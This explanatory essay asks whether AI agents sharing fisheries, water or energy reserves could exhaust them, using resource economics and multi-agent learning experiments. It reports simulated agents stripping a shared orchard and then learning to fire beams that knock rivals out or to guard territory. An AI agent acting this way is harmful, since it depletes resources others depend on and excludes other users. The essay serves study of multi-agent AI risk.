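# Could AI agents that share a natural resource or a power system exhaust it?

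## The commons problem and the argument that AI agents could cause it

A common-pool resource is hard to keep others from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the rest. Fish stocks, groundwater, grazing land and forests are the usual examples. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long studied how people share such resources, because users who each pursue their own gain can together ruin a resource they all depend on. Since at least the early 1990s, computer scientists have asked whether programs would do the same. More recently, AI safety researchers have begun to list the ruin of shared resources among the harms that groups of AI agents could cause in the real world.

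### A lake with ten boats

Suppose ten boats fish one lake. The stock is the amount of fish in the lake now. Regrowth is the amount that the lake adds by the next season, and it depends on the stock, since fish come from fish. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, take a simple growth rule from the economics of commercial fisheries. If the boats leave x tonnes in the water, the next season opens with

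x · e^(r(1 − x/S)) tonnes,

where S is the level at which an unfished lake settles and r is the growth rate. Put S at 100 tonnes and r at 1. A lake left at 100 tonnes adds nothing, because it is already full. Left at 50 tonnes it grows to about 82, so the boats could take 32 tonnes every season for as long as they liked. Left at 10 tonnes it grows only to about 25, and an empty lake stays empty.

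Now add open access, a situation in which anyone may take from the resource and no rule limits how much. One skipper considers landing an extra tonne when the lake would otherwise keep 50. The next season then opens about 0.8 tonnes poorer, and if the ten boats share that loss evenly, the skipper bears 0.08 tonnes of it against a gain of one. At a stock of 10 tonnes the same extra tonne costs the lake more than two tonnes next season. The group is plainly worse off for it, but the skipper's share of the loss is still only about 0.2 tonnes. (This counts one season ahead. A skipper who looks further would count more.)

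The biologist Garrett Hardin made this reasoning famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from the extra grazing, because all the herdsmen share it. So every herdsman keeps adding animals, and Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Later retellings tend to omit his condition that the trouble begins when use reaches what the land can carry. Before then, the pasture may do well for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep people and cattle few. Hardin's remedies were private property where someone can fence the resource, and otherwise coercion that the users themselves agree to, such as taxes and legal limits. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented many communities that avoid the ruin.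 *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises their methods as monitoring, graduated sanctions and governance at several levels.

### Two kinds of agent

Most experiments with artificial users of a commons have used learning agents, which are programs that change their behaviour by trial and error to obtain more reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after it acts, such as 1 for every fish caught. The agent's policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does, usually by giving a probability for each possible action. The policy starts out close to random. The agent then shifts it towards actions that have brought more reward, while still trying others occasionally in case one of them works better.

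An agent of this kind normally maximises a sum of the next reward and later ones, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fish caught a hundred periods from now counts for a little over a third as much as a fish caught today, but with a factor of 0.9 it counts for practically nothing. Two agents with the same learning method can therefore treat the same lake very differently if their discount factors differ.

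The problem gets harder when several agents learn at once. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment of this type, in which a group of agents gathers apples in a simulated orchard. Each agent learns independently, from its own partial view and the apples it gathers itself. It treats the other agents as part of its surroundings, which keep changing because the others are learning too. Its reward does not account for apples that other agents fail to find. The designer of the simulation thus builds in the self-interest that Hardin had to argue herdsmen have.

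A designer can also reward an agent for its neighbours' results. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) trained four valve controllers that drew on one water plant. Each controller's reward was the water it delivered plus a weighted share of what its neighbours delivered. A weight of zero rewards an agent only for its own deliveries, while a weight of one gives connected agents a common total to pursue. How selfish a learning agent is depends on a choice like this one by whoever writes the reward.

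A language-model agent, by contrast, is a large language model that receives a goal and repeatedly chooses actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts through whatever software tools it has, observes the outcome, and starts again. The developer trains the model beforehand. Some of that training is also trial and error, but on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result, and usually not on the job the agent is later given. While working, the agent can change tactics in response to results, but the underlying model usually stays the same.

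A language-model agent can learn about overfishing from its training text, where the idea is common, without having to deplete any lakes itself. But its behaviour depends on the wording of its goal. Reid and colleagues point to a gap between what a principal (the person or organisation that an agent acts for) intends and what the agent does at runtime. If the instructions don't mention sustainability, the agent may ignore it. Even if they do, the agent may weigh it against short-term yield differently than the principal intended.

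### The argument in four premises

The worry about AI and shared resources usually appears in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Agents with separate aims deplete a shared stock, either while they learn or once they have finished training.
2. The agents that companies and public bodies deploy will resemble the agents in the experiments.
3. Those agents will control extraction in places where nothing else limits it: no quota, no price, no person who steps in.
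4. The damage will last, and it will exceed what human users would have done in the same place.

The conclusion that AI agents endanger the resources they draw on, such as fisheries, water and energy reserves, depends on all four premises. The first premise alone is only a finding about simulations. If the third is false, a quota prevents overfishing regardless of what the boats' software has learned. If the fourth is false, the AI agents are only continuing harm that was happening anyway.

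Turner (1993) gave an early statement of the first premise in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, a paper for a workshop on distributed AI, the field that researchers now call multi-agent systems. Turner held that a resource is doomed when rational agents use it near its capacity, and that the same problem will arise among artificial agents that share one. Most people today would state this less confidently. Turner also hoped that solutions found in AI testbeds would help people manage fisheries, whales and rainforests, but did not present these as places where AI would do damage.

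In this early literature, the shared resource was often computing equipment. *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (Jensen and Lesser, 2002) describes a hypothetical processor with a capacity of 100 units, shared by ten agents. Switching between agents uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 units for useful work, exactly the 8 that each agent requires. An eleventh agent gains by joining but reduces the useful total to 78. Jensen and Lesser use the term "social pathology" for cases like this, in which a change that helps one agent hurts the whole system. The harm in this example is congestion, which occurs when too many users are active at the same moment and ends when they spread out. The processor works as well as before once the eleventh agent leaves, but a fish stock may not recover after the extra fishing stops.

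*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is now the most natural source to cite for this argument because it names real resources and real deployers. It warns that profit-seeking companies might soon deploy advanced agents that "either use or manage common resources", including communication networks, web services, roads and natural resources. Without ways to govern such agents, it says, these resources may quickly run out or become inaccessible to all but a few powerful actors. The report then briefly describes GovSim, a test in which groups of language models share a simulated fishery, pasture or pollution limit, and adds that without further protections such systems may "replicate or even accelerate the tragedy of the commons".

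Hammond and colleagues also argue that AI might make an old problem worse, because it can help people get past the technical, legal and social barriers that ordinarily limit selfish behaviour. Their example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Few people do this by hand because it is tedious, and restaurant booking systems depend on that. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but a fishery is quite different, because boats, fuel and licences limit the catch far more than tedium does.

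The same report says that AI could also help settle such conflicts, for instance by monitoring agreements or mediating between the parties. Its warning applies even to agents that obey their owners. An agent that faithfully serves one fishing company will take what suits that company, so making each agent loyal to its owner does not solve the problem. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make the same point in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, mostly about digital commons such as public databases, open-source code and computing power.

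The most complete recent version of this argument comes from Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, who wrote it for the Australian government in August 2026. They imagine agents that trade energy or manage a grid, drawing on a reservoir's water or a transmission line's capacity. Each agent takes an amount that makes sense for its own task, but together they take more than the resource can sustain. They argue that voluntary restraint will not help, because an organisation that tells its agents to hold back soon loses out to competitors whose agents do not. So they want a shared framework to enforce limits, such as quotas, prices, and automatic cut-offs when total extraction passes a threshold.

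The same mechanism operates in all of their examples, but the chance of permanent loss differs more than the common label suggests. Reid and colleagues open with a team of agents that uses up a daily allowance of credits for an online service, which is restored in full the next morning. An overloaded transmission line is a case of congestion, although an overload can also cause damage. The reservoir does hold a stock, but rain refills it however full it is, so running it down does not slow its recovery the way overfishing slows a fishery's.

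Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski (2021) wrote *AISC5 Retrospective* about a project from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research on AI safety. They said that results from the simulated orchard have "alarming implications for real world problems". They were alarmed by how the agents there stopped depleting the apples, which was by knocking rivals out of the game for a while and keeping others off a patch of ground. They added that the original experimenters had described this behaviour without recommending it. Dougherty and colleagues are sometimes counted among those who raised the alarm about depletion, but their concern, though real, is about what selfish agents may learn to do to each other and doesn't support the claim that agents will exhaust a resource.

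These warnings contain little on the third premise beyond the expectation that deployment is coming. Some engineers share that expectation and welcome it. Pretorius and colleagues envision learned control systems playing an ever larger part in managing water and any other common-pool resource. But they envision each control system as a component within a larger system that institutions run, which is nearly the opposite of open access.

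### Harm during learning and harm after it

The first premise contains an "either ... or", and people often confuse its two halves. In one version of the argument, the harm comes while the agents are learning. The orchard experiment suggested this version, since its agents stripped the trees midway through training and later returned to harvesting sustainably. The damage was temporary because each run of the simulation, called an episode, ends with a reset that restores every apple, while the agents keep what they have learned. A lake does not reset, so agents could use up its fish before they learn restraint.

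This version of the argument depends heavily on where the agents learn. If a developer trains them in a simulator, they can exhaust the simulated resource without doing real harm. They do real harm only if they learn on the actual resource, or keep learning after someone puts them in charge of it. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that adapt while deployed to have a competitive advantage, so the possibility is worth taking seriously, but it is a further assumption that needs its own evidence.

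In the other version of the argument, agents cause the harm after their training is over, so it makes no difference how safely they learned. If each agent gains by taking more, whatever the others do, then well-trained agents will take more, and further training of the same kind will only make them better at it. This version applies to language-model agents, since they are usually fully trained before they are used. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues test it by telling such agents to secure their own electricity and letting them draw on a common reserve.

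The two versions call for different remedies and different evidence. Training in a simulator mostly solves the first but does nothing about the second, which requires changing what the agents gain by taking, through quotas, prices or a reward that accounts for the other users. A curve that dips and recovers during training is evidence for the first version and, if anything, weak evidence against the second.

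### What would count as a danger

"Danger" must be defined too, or the fourth premise cannot be tested. A reasonable definition is lasting loss that would not have happened without the AI. Requiring the loss to be lasting excludes the daily credits and the crowded processor. It also excludes some overuse, which economists define as taking more than serves the group best. For example, boats that keep a lake's fish stock at 20 tonnes when 50 would feed everyone better waste a good deal, but the stock can recover if they fish less. The loss is lasting if the stock has fallen so low that it does not recover, or recovers only very slowly.

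The other half of the definition compares the agents with what people would actually have done, which often falls short of good management. The phrase "replicate or even accelerate" covers two different cases. Agents that replicate the tragedy add nothing to the loss in a fishery that people were already exhausting, but they add a great deal if they replace a community that had kept its catch within limits for generations. Acceleration can do harm even if people were also on course to exhaust the fishery, because a decline over thirty years gives a regulator time to notice and close it, while a decline over two seasons may not.

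## Overuse, depletion and collapse: when self-interest destroys a resource

Hardin's herdsmen ruin their pasture, but his argument shows only that they will put too many animals on it. Overgrazing could leave thin grass that feeds every herd poorly for centuries, or it could leave bare soil. The outcome depends on how the resource grows, how much it costs to harvest, how many users there are and how far ahead they look. Economists have worked out much of this for fisheries, using models simple enough to follow by hand.

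### How much a stock can give

The usual growth rule is the logistic one. Write S for the stock at the moment and K for the level at which an unfished lake settles. (In the earlier formula, S stood for that level.) In each period the lake adds

rS(1 − S/K),

where r is the growth rate. The first part, rS, is what the fish would add if they had unlimited room, and the bracket shrinks it towards zero as the lake fills up. With K at 100 tonnes and r at 0.4 a year, the lake adds 3.6 tonnes when it holds 10, 10 tonnes when it holds 50, and 3.6 again when it holds 90. Regrowth always peaks at half of K, where it equals rK/4. That peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that regrowth can replace year after year.

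Regrowth can replace any catch below the maximum sustainable one at two different stock sizes. In this lake, a yearly catch of 9.6 tonnes holds the stock steady at either 60 or 40 tonnes. At 40 tonnes the boats work harder for the same catch, so they are overusing the lake, although nobody could tell from the size of the catch. The stock has not collapsed, since two years without fishing would bring it back to almost 60 tonnes. Depletion means that the stock has fallen, and some depletion is desirable because the stock doesn't grow when the lake is full.

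### Five users and a hundred tonnes

A simpler lake shows how overuse can lead to collapse. Its rules resemble those of the fishery in GovSim, the test that Hammond and colleagues describe. The lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, five users fish it, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes.

If each user takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and double to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, they catch 60 tonnes in the first month and leave 40, which doubles to 80. In the second month they catch another 60 and leave 20, which doubles to 40. In the third month they want 60 tonnes but take the 40 that are there, leaving no fish to reproduce.

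At that point the greedier group is still ahead, with 32 tonnes per user against 30, but it falls behind in the fourth month and stays behind. The margin for error is small. If four users take 10 tonnes a month and the fifth takes 12, the lake holds 96, 88, 72 and 40 tonnes at the start of months two to five, and it is empty by the end of month five.

The stock collapses partly because these users take a fixed tonnage, which becomes a larger share of the stock as it shrinks. Users who monitored the fish in the lake could stop in time. Even if the stock had fallen to 40 tonnes, two months without fishing would refill the lake.

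### Gordon's fishery

Real fishers do respond to a shrinking stock, if only because the fish get harder to find. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, the economist Gordon (1954) traced most talk of depletion and overexploitation in fisheries to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning revenue left over after paying for boats and crews. Under open access, any surplus attracts more boats until the average boat only just covers its costs and the surplus is gone.

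In the logistic lake, suppose each boat catches 1% of the stock per year, fish sell for 1,000 a tonne, and a boat costs 200 a year to run. A boat then breaks even when the lake holds 20 tonnes of fish, so new boats stop entering at that point. A stock of 20 tonnes grows by 6.4 tonnes a year, which supports 32 boats, with total revenue and total costs both at 6,400. An owner who wanted the largest yearly profit would run 16 boats, keep the stock at 60 tonnes, catch 9.6 tonnes a year and make a profit of 6,400. Compared with this, open access results in twice as many boats, a third less fish caught and no profit.

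Yet the lake's stock stays at 20 tonnes, because scarce fish are expensive to catch and the fleet stops growing. The stock at which it stops equals a boat's cost divided by the product of the price of fish and the share of the stock that one boat catches. This formula doesn't include the growth rate of the fish, so the remaining stock is not guaranteed to be biologically safe.

The economist Partha Dasgupta raised a similar objection to Hardin in 1982, which *On the sustainability of a common property resource* (Akao and Sorger, 2012) recounts. A herdsman may ignore the harm an extra animal does to the others, but he still has to pay for its keep. If his costs rise quickly with the size of his herd, the herds stop growing before they ruin the pasture. Akao and Sorger also distinguish open access from a resource with a fixed group of users, who have to take one another into account. Hardin's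 story is about open access, where newcomers arrive as long as there is a profit.

### The fish war

Gordon's fishery has so many boats that none gains by sparing fish for next year. When there are only a few users, each knows that the fish it leaves may still be there next season, but also that the others may take them first. Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled this situation with two users in *The Great Fish War*, and the model extends easily to n users.

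The stock is measured in units where an unfished lake settles at 1. If the users leave y, the next season opens with y^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Each user values a catch c at log c, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. Each discounts later seasons by a factor β and decides how much to take based on the current stock.

Suppose every user takes a fixed share of whatever stock there is. One per cent more fish at the start of a season then means one per cent more catch in that season, α per cent more in the next, α² per cent more in the one after, and so on. With discounting, these gains add up to 1 + αβ + (αβ)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − αβ). The fish left in the water count only from next season, so their weight is αβ times that sum. A user who takes c and leaves y therefore maximises

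log c + [αβ/(1 − αβ)] · log y,

and every bit added to c comes off y. At the best point the two marginal gains are equal, which gives

y = c · αβ/(1 − αβ).

Each user is content when the fish left in the water are a certain multiple of its own catch, and nobody sets them against the total catch. Since the stock consists of n catches plus the remainder, the share left to regrow is

αβ / (n − (n − 1)αβ).

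With α at 0.5 and β at 0.9, a single owner leaves 45% of the stock each season, while five rivals leave about 14%. At this value of α, the stock also settles at 0.45 under the owner and 0.14 under the rivals. The total catch per season is 0.25 under the owner and 0.12 under the rivals, so each of the five gets about half of what a joint plan would bring. The rivals badly overuse the lake, but the stock survives. Even specialists confuse overuse with collapse. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018), which solves the game for any number of countries, says in passing that the stock runs down to zero, but this doesn't follow from its own solution.

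There is some reason to doubt the survival result, though, because it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. When α is 0.5, a remnant of 0.0001 regrows to 0.01 in one season, a hundredfold increase that few animals could manage. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, point out that this growth rule leaves a positive stock in the long run under each kind of strategy they study. The logarithmic utility also makes an empty lake infinitely bad for these users, because the log of zero is minus infinity. A learning agent that scores one point per fish faces no such penalty.

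As more users are added, they leave less of the stock to regrow. With a hundred users, the same formula leaves 0.8%. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) reports a similar result for fish that grow logistically and spread through the water. There is a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own) whose total catch shrinks towards zero as the number of players rises.

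### More than one possible outcome

Self-interest can also leave the stock above the level that serves the group best, unlike in the examples so far. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, Dutta and Sundaram (1993) studied equilibria of games like the fish war, in which users base their decisions only on the current stock, and constructed an example where the users take too little. This can happen when each user expects a lower stock to set off a rush by the others, so that nobody dares to fish the lake down to its most productive level. But Dutta and Sundaram also proved that, whether users take too much or too little, their payoffs in such equilibria always fall short of what they could achieve together.

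The outcome depends heavily on what users can observe, and more information does not always improve it. Amir and Nannerup compared three versions of the two-user fish war. In the first, the users commit to a full schedule of catches and harvest exactly as a single owner would. Because the rival's schedule is fixed, any fish a user spares will still be there for that user later. In the second, the users react to the current stock, which gives the worst result of the three because a rival who sees a larger stock takes more of it. A learning agent whose policy depends only on the current stock is a user of this second kind.

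In the third version, the users also remember who took what, so they can agree on restraint and threaten to return to the fish war if anyone cheats. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.9, that threat is enough to hold two users to the owner's harvest, but it may not restrain a large fleet. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, found that for fish that move around freely, the number of users who can sustain such an arrangement is "not very high" at reasonable discount rates and depends on costs.

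The same users can also have two possible equilibria, one that preserves the lake and one that empties it. In the five-user lake, suppose each user scores one point per tonne. If all of them keep to 10 tonnes a month, each earns a discounted total of 10/(1 − β) points, where β is the monthly discount factor. A user who takes more can take all 60 tonnes that the others leave, but this kills the lake. Restraint is therefore at least as good if 10/(1 − β) is at least 60, which requires a β of at least 5/6, or about 0.83. But if a user expects the other four to grab everything, holding back would save no fish, so this user grabs as well and the lake is empty in the first month. This is an equilibrium however patient the users are.

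Sorger (1998), in *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, proved a more general result of this kind. If the resource is productive enough, there are infinitely many equilibria. Players overuse the resource in all of them, but in some the stock stays close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough players, it is also an equilibrium for every player to take as much as possible.

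Akao and Sorger went further and showed that practically any path of a stock, sustainable or not, is an equilibrium of some game that meets standard economic assumptions. They choose the path first and then construct users' preferences and a harvesting technology to fit it, which may require the users to be very impatient. For a given lake with given users, the range of outcomes is much narrower, so theory can still rule some out.

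### What turns overuse into collapse

Impatience is the best understood cause. The threshold of 5/6 in the doubling lake comes from the general formula n/(n + 1) for n users. A sole owner preserves the lake at any monthly discount factor above 0.5, while two users need one above 0.67 and a hundred need one above 0.99. Amir and Nannerup find the same pattern for two users whose benefit from a catch is its logarithm and a stock that grows by a constant factor. At some growth rates, a stock that would grow under the efficient plan dies out when two rivals share it. (The paper swaps its two growth formulas by mistake, but the conclusion holds once this is corrected.) Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed that self-interested users sharing a scarce energy reserve would preserve it at a discount factor of 0.95 and run it down at 0.90.

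The relevant discount factor covers the time the resource needs to regrow, during which a learning agent may act many times. If the lake takes a hundred of the agent's steps to double, a factor of 0.99 per step comes to about 0.37 per doubling. An agent that discounts this heavily would empty the lake even if it had no rivals, and by its own objective that would not be overuse. Collapse can also be the best outcome for an impatient group. Akao and Sorger cite a model by Dockner and Nishimura in which rivals preserve a stock that cooperating users would choose to exhaust.

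Many species also have a minimum viable stock. Below it, deaths outnumber births even without fishing, perhaps because the animals can't find mates or because small groups defend themselves poorly against predators. Biologists call the underlying pattern, in which animals do worse when they are few, the Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Allee. A common way to write it multiplies the logistic rule by one more factor:

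rS(1 − S/K)(S/A − 1),

where A is the minimum viable stock. For S below A, the last bracket is negative and the stock shrinks on its own. With A at 20 tonnes, K at 100 and r at 0.4, a lake that holds 15 tonnes loses about 1.3 tonnes in the next year if everyone stays ashore.

The five rivals in the fish war left a stock at 14% of its unfished level, which was wasteful but stable under a growth rule with no such threshold. If they harvested a species with a threshold at 20% in the same way, they would destroy it. Users who know where the threshold lies have a strong reason to stay above it, because taking one tonne too many would end all future catches. So the danger is greatest when they don't know where it lies, or when they expect the others to cross it anyway.

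Gordon's fleet stopped at 20 tonnes only because a boat caught less as the fish thinned out. But some fish gather in dense schools, and a boat with sonar may fill its nets nearly as fast from the last few schools as from a full lake. Fishing then stays profitable until the fish are almost gone. The doubling lake also lacks this limit, because its users can take a tonne at no cost whether the lake holds 100 tonnes or 20. An experiment without harvest costs therefore leaves out one of the main reasons real overuse often stops short of collapse.

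Users with a sound rule can still exhaust a resource if their information is out of date. Suppose the five users of the doubling lake agree to take half the stock every month, and disease then cuts the stock from 100 tonnes to 60. If their count is current, they take 30 tonnes, the remaining 30 doubles, and the stock stays at 60. If their count is a month old, they think the lake still holds 100 tonnes, so they take 50 and leave 10, which grows to 20. The next month their count is 60, so they try to take 30 tonnes and catch the last 20.

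The fixed schedules that worked well for Amir and Nannerup would fail under the same shock, and they limit their result to settings without randomness. People also cope badly with such uncertainty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which participants took more from a shared resource when they were unsure how much there was.

### Why better fishing can leave everyone poorer

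More capable users may not manage a resource better. Suppose the 16 boats in the owner's fleet on the logistic lake now each belong to a different skipper. Each boat lands 0.6 tonnes a year and earns 400 after costs. A free improvement in gear then raises the share of the stock that a boat can catch each year from 1% to 2%.

The first skipper to adopt the new gear lands 1.15 tonnes, with little effect on the other fifteen. But every skipper has the same reason to adopt it. Once all of them have, the lake's fish stock settles at 20 tonnes, each boat lands 0.4 tonnes, and each skipper earns 200, half as much as before. No skipper can gain by going back, since a boat with the old gear would land only about 0.2 tonnes from the smaller stock. A sole owner would have used the new gear to still land 9.6 tonnes with eight fewer boats, saving the cost of running them.

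If newcomers can join, the result is even worse. With the better gear, a boat breaks even at a stock of 10 tonnes, so the fleet fishes the lake down to that level, and the yearly catch drops from 6.4 tonnes to 3.6. If the species had a minimum viable stock of 15 tonnes, the new fleet would push the stock below it, whereas the old fleet would have stopped before then. Any gain in skill has this effect if it increases how much a user can take without changing the user's reasons for taking it.

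### What this means for the first premise

The first premise, that agents with separate aims deplete a shared stock, covers two claims. One is that such agents will waste part of what the stock could yield unless something, such as a credible threat or a binding commitment, holds them back. This is about as safe as any prediction in economics. The other is that they will destroy the stock, which is predicted only for particular combinations of growth rule, harvest cost, patience and number of users.

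These results apply to learning agents only indirectly. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) states that most methods for training several agents together are designed to reach Nash equilibria, which in many such games leave everyone worse off than necessary. Where a game has both a restrained equilibrium and a ruinous one, the mathematics does not determine which of them the agents will find, so an experiment is needed. If the agents in an experiment empty their lake, the designer's choices may explain the collapse just as well as the agents' self-interest does. A regrowth rule with a sharp threshold can be enough to cause it, as can free harvesting or a short time horizon.

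Equilibrium analysis also leaves out the harm that agents may do while they are still learning. In a lake with a minimum viable stock, a few seasons of bad policies could wipe out the fish before the agents reach an equilibrium that would have preserved them.

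## Agents that exhaust a resource while they learn

Much of the worry about learning agents goes back to the orchard experiment by Perolat and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Their agents stripped the orchard partway through training but later stopped. Other researchers have since rebuilt the game several times, usually under the name Harvest, and their results suggest that the collapse recurs more reliably than the recovery.

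### The orchard

The orchard is a grid of squares, some of which hold apples. An agent collects an apple by stepping onto its square, and scores one point. The apple can grow back in the same place, and its chance of doing so in any one step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
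| more than 4 | 0.1 |

In a full patch, a picked apple grows back after about ten steps on average. When only one apple remains nearby, regrowth takes about a hundred. A patch needs at least one apple to recover. If agents pick the last one, the patch stays bare until the 1,000-step episode ends and the game restores every apple.

Twelve agents share the orchard. Each sees only the part of the grid around and ahead of it, and can move, turn, stand still or fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps. Nobody gains or loses points directly from the beam, but the target can't pick apples during those steps, and the shooter loses picking time while aiming.

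The agents use a method called Q-learning. For whatever it currently sees, an agent estimates the discounted total of points that would follow from each action it could take. After every step it moves its estimate for the action it took towards

r + γ · (its highest estimate for what it sees next),

where r is the points it just scored and γ is the discount factor, here 0.99. There are far too many possible views to list in a table, so a small neural network produces the estimates. Researchers call this combination a deep Q-network, or DQN. At the start of training all the agents' actions are random. The random share then falls gradually to one in ten, and the rest of the time each agent takes the action with its highest estimate.

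Suppose a patch is down to its last apple, with ten bare squares around it. Each square has a 1% chance of regrowing an apple per step, so a second apple should appear in about ten steps. An agent on its own does better by waiting, because it loses little by the delay and the patch survives. With eleven others around, one of them will probably take the apple first. The agent that waited then gets nothing, so it lowers its estimate of the reward from waiting.

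Perolat and colleagues also tested a single agent on a smaller map, where even an agent moving at random sometimes strips every tree. It learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible route. This control suggests that the discount factor was high enough for restraint to earn more reward and that the algorithm could learn restraint, so the failure with twelve agents probably had to do with how many there were.

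### Naïvety, tragedy and maturity

The orchard stays healthy for about the first 900 episodes, a phase Perolat and colleagues call naïvety. The agents wander, pick whatever they come across, and slowly learn to head for dense patches. They find no use for the beam and soon stop firing it. Their total harvest is already close to its peak, although no agent has learned to limit its picking.

In the next phase, which the researchers call tragedy, the agents have become so good at finding apples that the patches have no time to recover. At the height of this phase, the whole orchard is bare about halfway through the episode. The number of apples the agents collect per episode falls to less than half of what it was when they moved at random.

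The catch recovers from about episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity. When apples are very scarce, an agent can gain by knocking out a rival that is about to take one. The agents discover this, and then start firing even when apples are more and more plentiful. Because each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, one hit every five steps would keep five of the twelve agents out of the orchard at any time. With fewer pickers, the apples last the whole episode, and the total catch ends slightly above its original level.

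The agents never learned to hold back when others were around. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents frequently stripped the orchard before the episode ended, even late in training. When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, it drove the others out of a small territory and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. On maps with walled areas that had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard such an area could take most of the apples for a long time.

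Late in training, after 3,000 episodes, an agent did better by firing the beam no matter how many others did, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to fire. But the group would have collected the most if only five had fired.

The agents did no harm while they were still unskilled. The orchard collapsed once they became competent, for much the same reason that better gear depleted the lake in the example of the sixteen skippers. If a company trains its agents elsewhere and deploys them already skilled, they skip the harmless phase.

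### How dependable the recovery is

Perolat and colleagues concluded from the third phase that trial and error might be a powerful way of reaching sustainable use. The evidence for this was thin from the start. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, requested the source code and asked how many runs were averaged in the main curves, which the caption does not give. The reviewer also questioned why a beam should be more realistic than the fine used in earlier experiments with human players.

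Later work has reproduced the collapse more readily than the recovery. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, saw all three phases again with DQN, though in a single run. They then switched to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps, using only recent experience. With PPO, the agents depleted the orchard and never recovered, no matter how long they trained or which settings the researchers tried. The researchers tentatively suggest that once every agent is greedy, recent experience contains only a stripped orchard, so the agents have nothing better to learn from. DQN, by contrast, also learns from stored experience of earlier play.

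Even with DQN, the harvest doesn't always recover. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten DQN agents with the beam available and averaged the results over ten runs. The harvest peaked early at about 67 apples per agent, then declined to roughly 50, and Wu reports no recovery. The average step at which the agents picked their apples fell from about 480 to 260, a sign that the orchard was running out earlier and earlier.

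The first half of the first premise, that agents deplete a shared stock while they learn, therefore has decent support in this one game. But the evidence that they later learn to manage the stock better comes only from the original experiment and one repeat run. For Caftory's PPO agents and Wu's agents, learning ended in collapse, so the harm occurred as much after training as during it.

### Reputation in place of force

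Because knocking out rivals is an unattractive way to save a commons, Dougherty and colleagues tested whether reputation could replace it. They rebuilt the orchard for ten agents and gave each a public score. An agent's score fell when it picked an apple or fired the beam, and rose when it passed an apple by. Isolated apples counted for more because the patch depends on them. Agents could see the scores of those nearby but earned no points for having a good one. The researchers hoped the agents would learn to fire at greedy neighbours and leave careful ones alone.

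This did not happen. In three trials, one without the beam, one with the beam, and one with both the beam and scores, the scores slightly reduced the firing and had a negligible effect on catches, sustainability and equality. The summary at the top of the write-up still describes the system as promoting cooperation, which the results don't support. Dougherty and colleagues suspect that the agents' policies were too similar for the scores to distinguish between them usefully. With only one trial per condition, the null result is weak evidence.

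Wu's later experiment suggests that the earlier agents lacked a reward tied to reputation. In both experiments, agents judge one another by fixed rules: taking one of the last two apples in view counts against an agent, and so does firing at an agent in good standing. Wu also includes an agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, in its reward at every step. The harvest rose above 110 apples per agent, more than double the baseline. Sharing opinions more widely made the harvest more sustainable, but when every agent heard every opinion, the apples were divided less equally, perhaps because agents with bad reputations could not escape repeated time-outs.

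A perfect reputation earns an agent one point per step, as much as an apple, and an episode has 1,000 steps. An agent could earn several times as much from its reputation as from picking apples. Wu's agents are self-interested only in the sense that they pursue their own reward, which strongly rewards good conduct.

Dougherty and colleagues considered changing the reward but rejected the idea as unrealistic, because they doubted that persuading users to take less would solve most real commons problems. That doubt is reasonable when the users are people, but someone writes an artificial agent's reward, so changing it is technically easy. However, a fishing company has no obvious reason to make the change unless its competitors do the same.

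### A fishery has no reset

If each episode were one real fishing season, the boats would fish harmlessly for 900 years, strip the sea every year for the next 600, and then begin to improve. This is only an illustration, since the game doesn't represent any particular length of time. A company that trained its software this way would go bankrupt long before the fish were in danger, so no company would do it.

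Perolat's agents stripped the orchard hundreds of times, with a reset after each episode, and they needed those repetitions to learn what the beam was useful for. A real fishery has no resets, so the first complete collapse would leave no fish and no further chance to learn.

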